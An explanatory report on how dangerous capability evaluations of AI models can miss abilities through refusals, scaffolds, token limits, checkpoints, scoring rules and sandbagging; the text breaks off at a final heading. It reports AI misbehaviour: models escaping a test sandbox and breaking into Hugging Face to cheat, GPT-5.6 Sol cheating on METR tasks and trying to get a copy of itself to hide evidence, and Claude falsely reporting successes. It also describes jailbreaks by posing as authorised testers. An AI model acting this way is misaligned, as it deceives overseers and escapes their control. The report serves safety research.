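# False assurance from dangerous capability evaluations that miss what a model can do

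## What is a dangerous capability evaluation, and what does it mean to under-elicit one?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. AI companies run these evaluations before releasing a new model, and some governments run their own. Both use the results to help decide whether a model can be released and with what protections. A model may fail such a test because it lacks the ability, or because the testers did not bring the ability out. In the second case, people who read the result can become too confident that the model lacks the ability.

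The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a hacking exercise called "The Last Ones". It is a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. A model can't complete it in a single reply. It has to run commands, read the results, notice its mistakes and try again, all of which uses tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model it tested could complete the range with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who allowed only one reply, or stopped every run at 10 million tokens, would have recorded a failure for every model, including any that could complete the range with more tokens. Even lower limits are common. AISI's own earlier estimates of progress on its shorter hacking tasks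 used a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common techniques, including prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, and generating many answers and keeping the best. Much of this happens in the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Testers also set an inference budget, the amount of computing the model may use on a task, measured in tokens, attempts or money. They can also fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of the kind of task they want to test. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

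The choice of scaffold alone can change an evaluation's conclusion. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) compared AI agents with human professionals on an authorised attempt to break into a real network. OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed half of the human participants when it ran in the ARTEMIS scaffold. The same model outperformed only two of them in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and did even worse in the CyAgent scaffold.

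An evaluation can also miss a capability because it runs the model too few times. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. The team ran the model about a thousand times through a simple scaffold, for less than $20,000 in total. The runs covered different files, so this was a wide search rather than repeated attempts at one problem. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have picked it out beforehand. A tester with money for only one run would very probably have missed the flaw.

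Under-elicitation means testing a model with less effort or skill than users or attackers can later bring, so the result understates what the model can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability measured in a test and the ability the same model shows with better elicitation. In the break-in exercise, for example, GPT-5 beat two of the professionals when run with Codex and half of them when run with ARTEMIS.

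A null result is a test result that does not show the dangerous capability. How strongly it suggests that the model lacks the capability depends on the test's sensitivity, a term from medicine that here means the probability that the test detects the capability if the model has it. If a model solves a task in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. Testing the same model would therefore detect the ability 5% of the time with one attempt, about 40% with ten, and about 92% with fifty.

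### How testers build an evaluation

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the nonprofit AI safety group Redwood Research, divides an evaluation into four steps: specify a measure of the risk, build a proxy task, elicit the model's capabilities on it, and extrapolate from the results. It helps to count scoring as a separate step, because it can also go wrong.

A dangerous capability evaluation starts with a specific threat, and "cyberattacks" is too vague. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, asks testers to name the harmful outcome, the actor, the resources the actor already has, and the bottleneck the model would remove. It defines an ability as dangerous when the ability "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Chemistry advice that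 is valuable to a trained chemist with a laboratory may be useless to a novice without one.

Testers cannot let a model attack a real power grid to see whether it would succeed, so they build a proxy task, a safe task that calls on the same skills. Examples include a cyber range and a set of questions about laboratory methods. They then try to elicit the relevant capabilities with whatever prompts, scaffolds, budgets and fine-tuning their resources allow, and score what the model does.

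A score of zero can have several causes. In the penetration-testing comparison, the agents Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and a third agent, Incalmo, stalled early because of its rigid plan. All three finished with no findings. ARTEMIS used the same underlying models as Claude Code and MAPTA and had no refusals. A reader who saw only the zero scores would have mistaken refusals and a bad scaffold for a lack of skill.

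The last step, extrapolating from the proxy to the real risk, is where the evidence is usually weakest. CSIS describes two biology studies. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a trial with 153 participants doing laboratory work, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage procedure. Treating the written test as a measure of bench work would have overstated the danger. But the laboratory trial's null result doesn't rule out an effect, and developers have since replaced the models it tested.

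### What a success proves and what a failure leaves open

A model that takes over a test network has shown that it can do so, but a success can still mislead in a few ways. The model may solve a known flaw from memory, which is partly why Carlini and colleagues moved to flaws that nobody had previously found. Models also cheat. CSIS recounts an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models under a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Scores earned this way are poor evidence about the intended tasks, though the break-in itself is fairly good evidence of hacking ability.

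A model's failure at a task tells us much less than a success would. It shows only that the model can do at least what it did in the test, and perhaps more. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that protections must cover more than the demonstrated abilities, by a margin that the test can't determine.

Someone deciding whether to release a model needs an upper bound on what it can do. Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that yields an upper bound on how badly a model will score on the risk measure in a given deployment. A model's failure on a test does not establish that bound without a further argument, and two are available.

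One argument that a model is safe from misuse rests on the skill of the testers. If a red team, a group that plays the attacker, is stronger than the real attackers and still cannot get the model to do harm, then real attackers probably cannot either. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists, whom they would likely outnumber and outclass. The 2024 paper on what evaluations can and cannot do likewise says that ruling out misuse requires testers who outperform attackers at finding and exploiting routes to harm.

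Attackers, though, keep getting better after a test is finished. Redwood Research concedes that a developer probably cannot assemble a team that matches the whole machine-learning research community, and proposes repeating the evaluation as scaffolds and training methods advance. Repeating the evaluation works only while the model stays on the developer's own servers. METR (2024), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, advises testers to estimate from the start what a model could do after plausible later enhancement, rather than what it can do as it stands. A companion study by METR (2024) recommends adding a safety margin, since outsiders might steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and improve it.

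The other argument depends on whether success was still rising with the budget when testing stopped. If it was, the testers have only a lower bound on what the model can do, but if it had levelled off, they have some reason to think they reached the ceiling. On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, AISI found that every model levelled off within its usual budget. But *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI's joint study with the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Runs at that limit cost around $10 on average, so plenty of attackers could afford them.

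*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model's score may stop rising with more compute because the model has reached its limit, or because the test's rules gave it no way to make good use of the extra compute. A plateau is therefore evidence about the model in the setup tested, and an attacker could use a different setup.

### With the refusals removed, and as shipped

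Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters, so a test of the released product measures the combined effect of the model's ability and its safeguards. To measure ability alone, testers use a version without the refusals, which Redwood Research calls a "helpful-only" model.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, show that tests of compliance and tests of ability can give very different results. They lacked access to models without safeguards, so they estimated ability from chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. Then they rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied. OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro both complied less than 15% of the time, but on the mild questions o1 scored 70–75% and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 45%. Those models are old now, but the result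 still shows that models with similar compliance rates can differ widely in ability. Anyone who got past the refusals would have had considerably better help with chemistry from o1 than from Gemini 1.5 Pro.

People do get past refusals. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) reports that basic prompting broke a model's safeguards immediately, and that more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the International AI Safety Report that such attacks have since become harder, though users still sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues conclude that companies should run and publish both kinds of test. A developer needs the first to know what would happen if the safeguards failed, and the second to know how easily they fail.

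### From a score to a release

Evaluation results affect decisions mainly through capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Developers set out their thresholds in documents called frontier AI safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. If a model reaches a threshold, the company adds measures such as restricted access; otherwise, it can release the model without them. As of February 2026, the frameworks differed in the risks they covered, how they defined thresholds, and what happened when a model crossed one. Outsiders also had no established way to check, before release, a developer's judgement that the remaining risk was acceptable.

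Under-elicitation can make a model appear to be below such a threshold when it is actually above it. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a large enough difference to cross a threshold. A developer that distrusts its own null result can make a precautionary designation, treating the model as above the threshold because the tests could not rule it out. Several companies did something similar in 2025. Their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and they released the models with additional safeguards.

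False assurance is unjustified confidence that a model is safe, produced by a test that found no dangerous ability. It does harm only when the model has the ability and someone acts less cautiously because of the result. The confidence does no damage if the model lacks the ability, however poor the test was. If the model has the ability but people ignore the result or keep strict safeguards anyway, little is lost except the money spent on testing.

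It is hard to know how often tests miss dangerous capabilities, but Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect that they do. They describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict either usefulness or risk in the real world. Benchmarks often overstate how useful a model is in practice, for instance because multiple-choice questions allow shortcuts. Tests can also miss problems that appear only when people use the product. In one study they cite, researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, yet their benchmark scores were almost the same as those of more reliable models. Models may also recognise a test (evaluation awareness) or deliberately underperform on it (sandbagging). Bengio and colleagues add that when red-teaming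 finds no risks, this does not mean the risks are low, particularly if the red team had limited access or resources.

Official testers have tried to warn against reading too much into their results. In its 2024 statement, AISI wrote that its evaluations were not comprehensive and that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe'". It gave no warranty of accuracy and took no responsibility for companies' release decisions. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* adds that the science is too young for independent evaluations to work as certification. The institute describes its tests more modestly, as an early warning system. But readers can ignore these disclaimers, and a framework that permits the release of models below a capability threshold still requires someone to judge whether a model is below it.

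The effect of a null result depends on what its reader would have done without it, which this report calls the default decision. A company that would have released the model at the same time with the same safeguards loses only what it spent on the test, and even a bad test occasionally finds something. A company that would otherwise have restricted access to the model, but releases it widely because the test found nothing, has made other people less safe. The company may still benefit overall, since many of the harms from AI fall on third parties. The standard way to weigh such cases is the value of information, which is the expected gain from deciding after seeing a test result instead of before. The claim that an under-elicited evaluation is worse than none is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who is worse off and compared with what default decision.

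## How does a test miss an ability that the model has?

The harm from null results depends partly on how often tests produce them for models that have the ability. During a test, the model may refuse the task, the scaffold may keep losing its notes, or the run may hit its token limit halfway through. Testers may skip fine-tuning, test an older version of the model, or use a scoring rule that hides some of its successes. The model may also underperform on purpose. Researchers have measured most of these effects, though some of the clearest measurements come from tests unrelated to dangerous capabilities.

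### Refusals

Tests usually score a refusal the same as a failed attempt, so Claude Code and MAPTA, which refused, were recorded as having no findings in the penetration-testing comparison. Refusals can hide considerable ability, as Bowen and colleagues found when they tested o1 on chemistry.

Testers can avoid refusals by using a helpful-only model. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, it had access to the final model and a "railfree" version. But a model that no longer refuses may still perform below its ability. Redwood Research suggests that even a helpful-only model may have picked up an aversion to dangerous tasks. It may also imitate how a human would answer when another method would work better. Redwood Research expects the aversion to be fairly easy to remove, because a model with a general aversion to harmful tasks will show it on many of them, so the developer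 only has to include a few in the training.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that training against explicit refusals might produce a model that stops refusing but quietly performs worse. This would be hard for testers to detect, because they can spot a refusal by reading the transcript, but an answer below the model's ability looks much like the answer of a weaker model.

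### The scaffold

The clearest measurement of a scaffold's effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games that come without instructions. Its makers ran one model in two scaffolds and published both sets of scores on the same day. The games test reasoning, and nobody uses them to decide whether a model is dangerous.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at the benchmark's games. The official scaffold threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also began deleting the oldest part. OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old history instead of losing it. Its score on the public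 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

This was a developer explaining away a poor score for its own product, so some suspicion was reasonable. But the benchmark's makers then found an even larger difference with OpenAI's next model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7% in the Standard scaffold, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In the Provider Adapter scaffold, which preserves its reasoning and summarises long histories, the score was 99.9%. Those two figures come from different settings for how hard the model thinks, but the gap is there at every setting:

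| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard scaffold was also more expensive at every setting, so a tester could not have closed the gap just by spending more. Someone who saw only the 17.5% would have concluded that GPT-6 Astra could hardly play these games.

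ARC Prize had a good reason to use the Standard scaffold, which lets it compare models from different companies under the same conditions. But attackers will use whatever setup works best, so the higher score is the relevant one for a dangerous capability evaluation. The gap between the scores may not be the same size in such an evaluation. A scaffold that loses earlier information lowers scores a lot in a long game where the player has to learn the rules, and hacking a network is more like that game than like a test made up of separate questions, where the loss would matter very little.

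A test can also miss an ability because the model never reaches the tasks that require it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a cyber range called "Cooling Tower", which focuses on operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment. Anthropic's model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network and failed to complete the range, so AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems. Any test that puts its tasks in sequence has this problem. If a model gets through the early steps in only 20% of runs, no more than 20% of runs can test its ability at the later ones.

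### The inference budget

AISI found that models solve some hacking tasks only after 10 million tokens. This is because longer tasks need more tokens. For 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the time each would take a skilled human with the fewest tokens any AI agent had needed to solve it. Token use rose with human time as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. There was a lot of variation around the trend, but it means that a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and serious cyberattacks tend to be long.

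The token limit has a large effect on AISI's headline measure, the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. For the best models, AISI estimated a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The second figure is probably an extrapolation, since AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives 12 hours as the length of the longest task in the suite. AISI says there that it knew the lower limit understated what models could do. It kept the limit because it wanted figures that it could compare over time, and because recent models succeeded so often without a limit that it could not calculate a horizon.

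A fixed token limit also hides more of a model's ability as models improve. AISI found that progress among models released over the past year looked about 60% faster with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. A tester who repeats last year's test with the same token limit may therefore miss more than they did last year.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found a similar pattern outside hacking. The study gave models larger token budgets, summarized old history, and let them submit an answer up to 999 times. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, evaluators typically allow about 64,000 tokens per attempt, and this study allowed 5 million. Newer models usually gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. Because the techniques were deliberately simple, the results are a lower bound on what a determined user could get.

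There are limits to what a model can do with more tokens. On AISI's medical tasks, models did no better when given more than the usual budget. In hacking, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate, so each further gain takes twice as many extra tokens as the one before. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) ran AI agents on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, and rated their solutions with Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. All the agents were still improving at the top of the range, but more slowly. By then, they gained less from each tenfold increase than they would have from making more independent attempts and keeping the best.

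A tester with a very large budget might therefore do better to divide it among several long runs. The best number of runs depends on the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, separate attempts helped most on question-and-answer tests and least on tasks where the model works in an environment that keeps the effects of its earlier actions, such as a computer network.

Even a large token budget can be too small to show the most a model can do. AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview 100 million tokens per run on "The Last Ones", and it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Its progress had not levelled off when the tokens ran out.

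### The wrong version of the model

A developer that wants test results before release has to give testers a saved version of the model, called a checkpoint, and may keep training the model afterwards. If the released checkpoint is more capable than the tested one, the results can understate what the released model can do.

Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview as a leap in hacking ability, and sceptics publicly replied that it scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found that both sides were partly right, because they were discussing different checkpoints. Some evaluators had tested an early version, which was very close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13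 months), while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

AISI tested both checkpoints on its cyber ranges. The first completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts and never completed "Cooling Tower". AISI reports that the newer one completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, luck could account for a good part of that difference, so Epoch AI's wider index is better evidence that the model had improved. But anyone who had relied on the first result would have believed that no AI model could complete "Cooling Tower".

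Epoch AI also gives a less obvious reason why the two models looked alike. Many of the benchmarks were nearly saturated, meaning both models scored close to the maximum. Such a test can't detect an improvement, even if the testers have the right checkpoint and a large budget.

### Scoring rules

Testers can run a model well and still get very different results depending on how they score it. METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

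METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours). Counting the cheating attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them left no data for several of the long tasks and gave a very uncertain estimate of 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

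The usual rule of marking a stolen answer as a failure is reasonable, since the model has not shown that it can do the work. But the model may still be able to do it, so the rule can make the model look less able than it is. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond rival models and did not reach OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied mainly on the long-term trend in AI progress and benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, and rather little on its own test.

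Evaluators also choose whether to count every attempt or only the best one. Most of the cyber benchmarks that Epoch AI collected use the average success rate of single attempts. On OpenAI's internal cyber ranges, the model gets 16 attempts and passes if any of them works. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would score 5% under the first rule and have a 56% chance of passing under the second, assuming the attempts are independent. Which rule is more realistic depends on the attack. Someone searching for flaws in a downloaded program can try as often as they like, while someone inside a well-defended network may set off an alarm on the first attempt.

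### Experiments with planted abilities

All these comparisons are limited as evidence about sensitivity. They show that a better test found more, but not how much it still missed, because nobody knows everything the model can do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding abilities in models and then checking whether elicitation could recover them.

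The researchers trained each model to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model if it did not. In the coding experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion. The score with the password showed what the model could do. The researchers then tried to recover that score without the password by fine-tuning the model. This is about as close as anyone has come to directly measuring how reliably elicitation reveals an ability that a model has.

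Fine-tuning worked well when the researchers had good examples to train on. In tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Examples from one subject also tended to unlock the model's ability in the others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

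When Greenblatt and colleagues used a weaker model's answers as examples, the model they were testing often still performed well below its true ability, however many answers they added. They point out that this weakens the conclusions of real evaluations that did something similar, including Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

They also tried reinforcement learning, where the trainer rewards the model for producing good answers without showing it any. This usually worked for code. It did much worse on maths when the model was imitating one that was very bad at maths, because a model that almost never gives a correct answer leaves the trainer with almost nothing to reward.

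Testers who skip fine-tuning may miss an ability that one good example would have revealed. But they need examples of the right kind. Greenblatt and colleagues report that training a model on subjects where it had never learned to hide its ability was not very effective, so a tester can't count on harmless practice questions to reveal a specific dangerous skill. And if the model is better at the task than any human, nobody can write a good example to train it on.

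Another objection is that fine-tuning might teach the model something new instead of revealing an ability it already had. This matters little if attackers can download the model, because they can fine-tune it too, and the harm is the same whether or not the model had the ability before. But if attackers can only send prompts to the developer's servers, a test that uses fine-tuning may overstate what they could do.

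Later researchers, including Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) in *The Elicitation Game*, also worked with password-locked models, but these may not closely resemble models that hide abilities without an artificial lock. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledged that a lock added at the end of training might be unusually shallow. In a small experiment, unlocking models that had the lock from the start took two to four times as much data. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that when a hidden ability is trivially easy to recover, recovering it mainly shows that the lock was weak. The paper presents models whose hidden abilities were harder to recover through either prompting or further training.

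*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tests an alternative to fine-tuning. The researchers use about 40 pairs of examples to compare a model's internal activity when it answers honestly with its activity when it underperforms. They then use the difference to restore performance without further training, and report that this works about as well as fine-tuning. They tried the method on five kinds of planted underperformance, and it reached its limits with a lock that also scrambled the model's internal representations. However, each experiment included a condition, such as the presence of the password, in which the researchers knew that the model was answering honestly. Someone testing a new model for a dangerous ability usually has no such condition to use for comparison.

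### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, set up a contest to detect hidden abilities. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests. The other three were harmless but had odd habits that might attract suspicion, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

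With 160 hours of work but no permission to train the models, the testers classified one of the five correctly. They identified one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three that weren't sandbagging. In another 80 hours, with training allowed, they found the sandbagging model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

Those results are less damaging to dangerous capability evaluations than they sound. The testers were trying to decide which models had been holding back, whereas a developer mainly needs to know what its model can do. Training on one correct demonstration of the test task worked very well for that purpose, restoring the full performance of both models that had been holding back. It sometimes improved the other models too, which made it hard for the testers to tell them apart. Prompting was unreliable, and neither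 training against refusals nor training on tasks where the models had not been holding back recovered the hidden performance.

Taylor and colleagues acknowledge limits to their findings. They had ten models, including those in a practice round, and one team of testers, which is too few to estimate a detection rate reliably. Training the models directly to underperform may have made them harder to catch than models that learn to underperform by accident. But a model that underperformed in pursuit of its own goals might resist training in ways that these did not.

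The evidence is mixed on whether released models sandbag on tests of dangerous capabilities. To do badly on tests but well elsewhere, a model has to recognise when it is being tested. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier research, some of it from Anthropic, in which models recognised evaluations and behaved differently as a result. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents during its own use of the model, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

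None of this is sandbagging, which means deliberately hiding an ability. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was cheating to get a higher score. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR also said it might be more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A traditional test before release could not show whether those models behaved better or only hid their misbehaviour. Finding out would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

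### What attackers can draw out, and what the model may do unprompted

Redwood Research separates two jobs that testers often do with the same tools. One, which it calls human-bounding elicitation, is to find out how much harm a person could do with the model by prompting it, building a scaffold or fine-tuning it. Most of the causes described above are failures at this job, and testers can avoid them by being at least as skilled and persistent as the attackers.

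Generalization-bounding elicitation is about what a model might do when something in real use triggers behaviour that never appeared in the test. There may be no attacker. For instance, a company might want to know whether a model that writes its software could insert hidden flaws. If the model deliberately performs badly whenever someone tests this, being more skilled than an attacker doesn't help the testers much. They need an argument that the model could not have done better on the test.

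Fine-tuning is the obvious way to draw out an ability that a model is holding back. Redwood Research thinks it should often work, because holding back is a simple habit and training that penalises it should remove it after a few examples, much as fine-tuning removes refusals. But it can fail, for instance when the people who write the demonstrations don't know the best way for a model to do the task. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, models checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so a model trained to copy the experts might do worse than one left to work its own way.

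Testers may also have too few tasks. Redwood Research imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who trains the model on five and tests it on the rest. If the model holds back on only one task, and that task is in the test set, the training won't correct it. One of Redwood's examples is secret cooperation with other AI systems, the sort of ability that a scheming model would have most reason to hide. Even when training does affect the behaviour, the model may still hold back a little. That is acceptable if the developer cares about average performance, but less so if a single success at a dangerous task would be a disaster.

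Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but it can reward only what the model tries. In the password experiments, it worked poorly when the model rarely produced a good answer. A model that deliberately avoided its best strategies would cause the same problem. Redwood Research suggests that people could propose strategies and check that the model really tries them, which would probably deal with the crudest cases.

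Redwood Research recommends that developers first try their methods on planted abilities. If fine-tuning recovers many kinds of hidden ability, developers have fairly good reason to trust it on a new one. But researchers can plant only abilities they already know how to bring out. For example, ordinary training might have no effect on a model's skill at learning over a month-long task, and then nobody could build a locked version to test their methods on.

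## Which abilities came to light only after testing was finished?

When a model has no deliberately planted abilities to check a test against, the best way to find out what the test missed is to see whether someone later gets more out of the same model than the testers did. These cases are easy to misread because the later result may come from a different model, the testers may have found the ability without anyone acting on it, or an attacker may only have got past the safeguards. It therefore helps to ask what the earlier test reported, what changed afterwards, what the same model then did, and whether anyone had relied on the earlier result.

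### Better scaffolds for old tests

SWE-bench Lite is a set of bug reports from real open-source software, and a model passes a task if its fix works. OpenAI reported in August 2024 that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one that outside researchers had built. Fixing bugs isn't dangerous in itself, but OpenAI used SWE-bench to help track how well its models could work on their own, a risk that its safety policy covered. Taking 2.7% as GPT-4's limit would have underestimated it by a factor of ten. No known release decision rested on that number, so the error probably did little harm.

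Google's Project Naptime, also from 2024, came closer to overturning a published reassurance. In Meta's CyberSecEval 2 security tests, models had done badly at exploiting flaws in small programs, and Meta took this as a sign that language models would not yet make much difference to real attacks. Google's security researchers then gave models the tools a human would use, such as a debugger and a code browser, and let them try several times. Scores on some of the tests reportedly rose as much as twentyfold. Meta may still have been right about real attacks, since the programs were small and artificial, but its scores were poor evidence for that conclusion.

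The third case from that year is less clear. InterCode-CTF is a set of hacking puzzles at about secondary-school level, and earlier teams had reported that models failed many of them. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reportedly solved nearly all of them with what it called plain agents, meaning ordinary prompting, standard tools and repeated attempts. Palisade also used newer models than some of the earlier teams had, so part of the improvement came from the models rather than from better elicitation.

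### The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed was working for the Chinese state, had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. By Anthropic's account, the group targeted roughly thirty organisations and got into a few. Claude did most of the hands-on work, and people stepped in mainly to approve the important steps. Claude also reported successes that had not happened, so the attackers had to check its work.

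The attackers got Claude to cooperate by posing as security professionals doing authorised tests and by splitting the attack into small requests that looked harmless. This was a failure of safeguards, and it would have happened even if Anthropic had measured Claude's hacking ability perfectly. It shows that Claude's refusals were easy to get around, which testers already knew about models in general.

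It is harder to say whether Anthropic had also underestimated the ability. Its system cards, which report how it tested each model, described improving results on practice hacking tasks for its 2025 models. Its safety policy had no formal capability threshold for cyberattacks at the time, so no test result could have placed Claude below one. In these tests, a model usually works alone against a fixed target. GTG-1002 was a skilled team that chose the targets, connected Claude to the team's own tools and corrected Claude's mistakes. A model working alone will often do worse than one with that help. The campaign suggests an elicitation gap, but nobody has published results for the same model in both setups, so the size of the gap is unknown.

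### OpenAI's judgement of GPT-5.6 Sol

A better-documented case began on 9 July 2026 with OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets two thresholds for hacking ability. A model reaches one of them, High, if it removes the bottlenecks to cyberattacks on a large scale, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

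A model reaches Critical if it can develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. The policy commits OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards, according to Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*.

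OpenAI treated Sol as High but judged that it was not Critical, so the null result concerned only the upper threshold. Sol had easily passed the lower one, scoring 96.7% on 63 practice challenges that OpenAI picked because an earlier model usually failed them.

OpenAI relied mainly on an internal evaluation called VulnLMP to rule out Critical. Sol received the source code of widely used, well-defended software, including browsers, and could look for flaws for days at a time with a large computing budget. The scaffold could pursue many leads in parallel, and an automatic checker determined whether each apparent flaw was real.

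Sol found credible flaws and turned some of them into partial exploits, which give an attacker some control over a program. One of these used a flaw that GPT-5.5 had only been able to use to crash the program. But Sol never produced a complete working exploit, which OpenAI attributed mainly to poor judgement about which leads deserved more work.

This was a serious attempt at elicitation, with far more effort than the tests of 2024. OpenAI was also fairly careful about what it claimed. It wrote in the card that Sol failed "in standard configurations". At launch, it said Sol had not produced a complete exploit for Chromium or Firefox under the conditions tested. It also warned that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people may use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave that uncertainty as one reason for stronger safeguards and a gradual release.

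But VulnLMP is the only evaluation that the card lists for the Critical threshold, and it mostly tests the first half of the definition. A model could be mediocre at finding flaws in a browser but good at attacking an organisation, where a leaked password or a badly connected service can be just as useful as a software flaw.

The closest evidence for the second half of the definition came from AISI. Sol completed AISI's corporate network exercise, "The Last Ones", in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It never completed a better-defended range, "Doing Life", but reached step 21 of 23 in three of its ten attempts. AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security if it already had access and someone directed it to do so. AISI also noted that both ranges were much smaller and simpler than a real company's network.

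### What Irregular found

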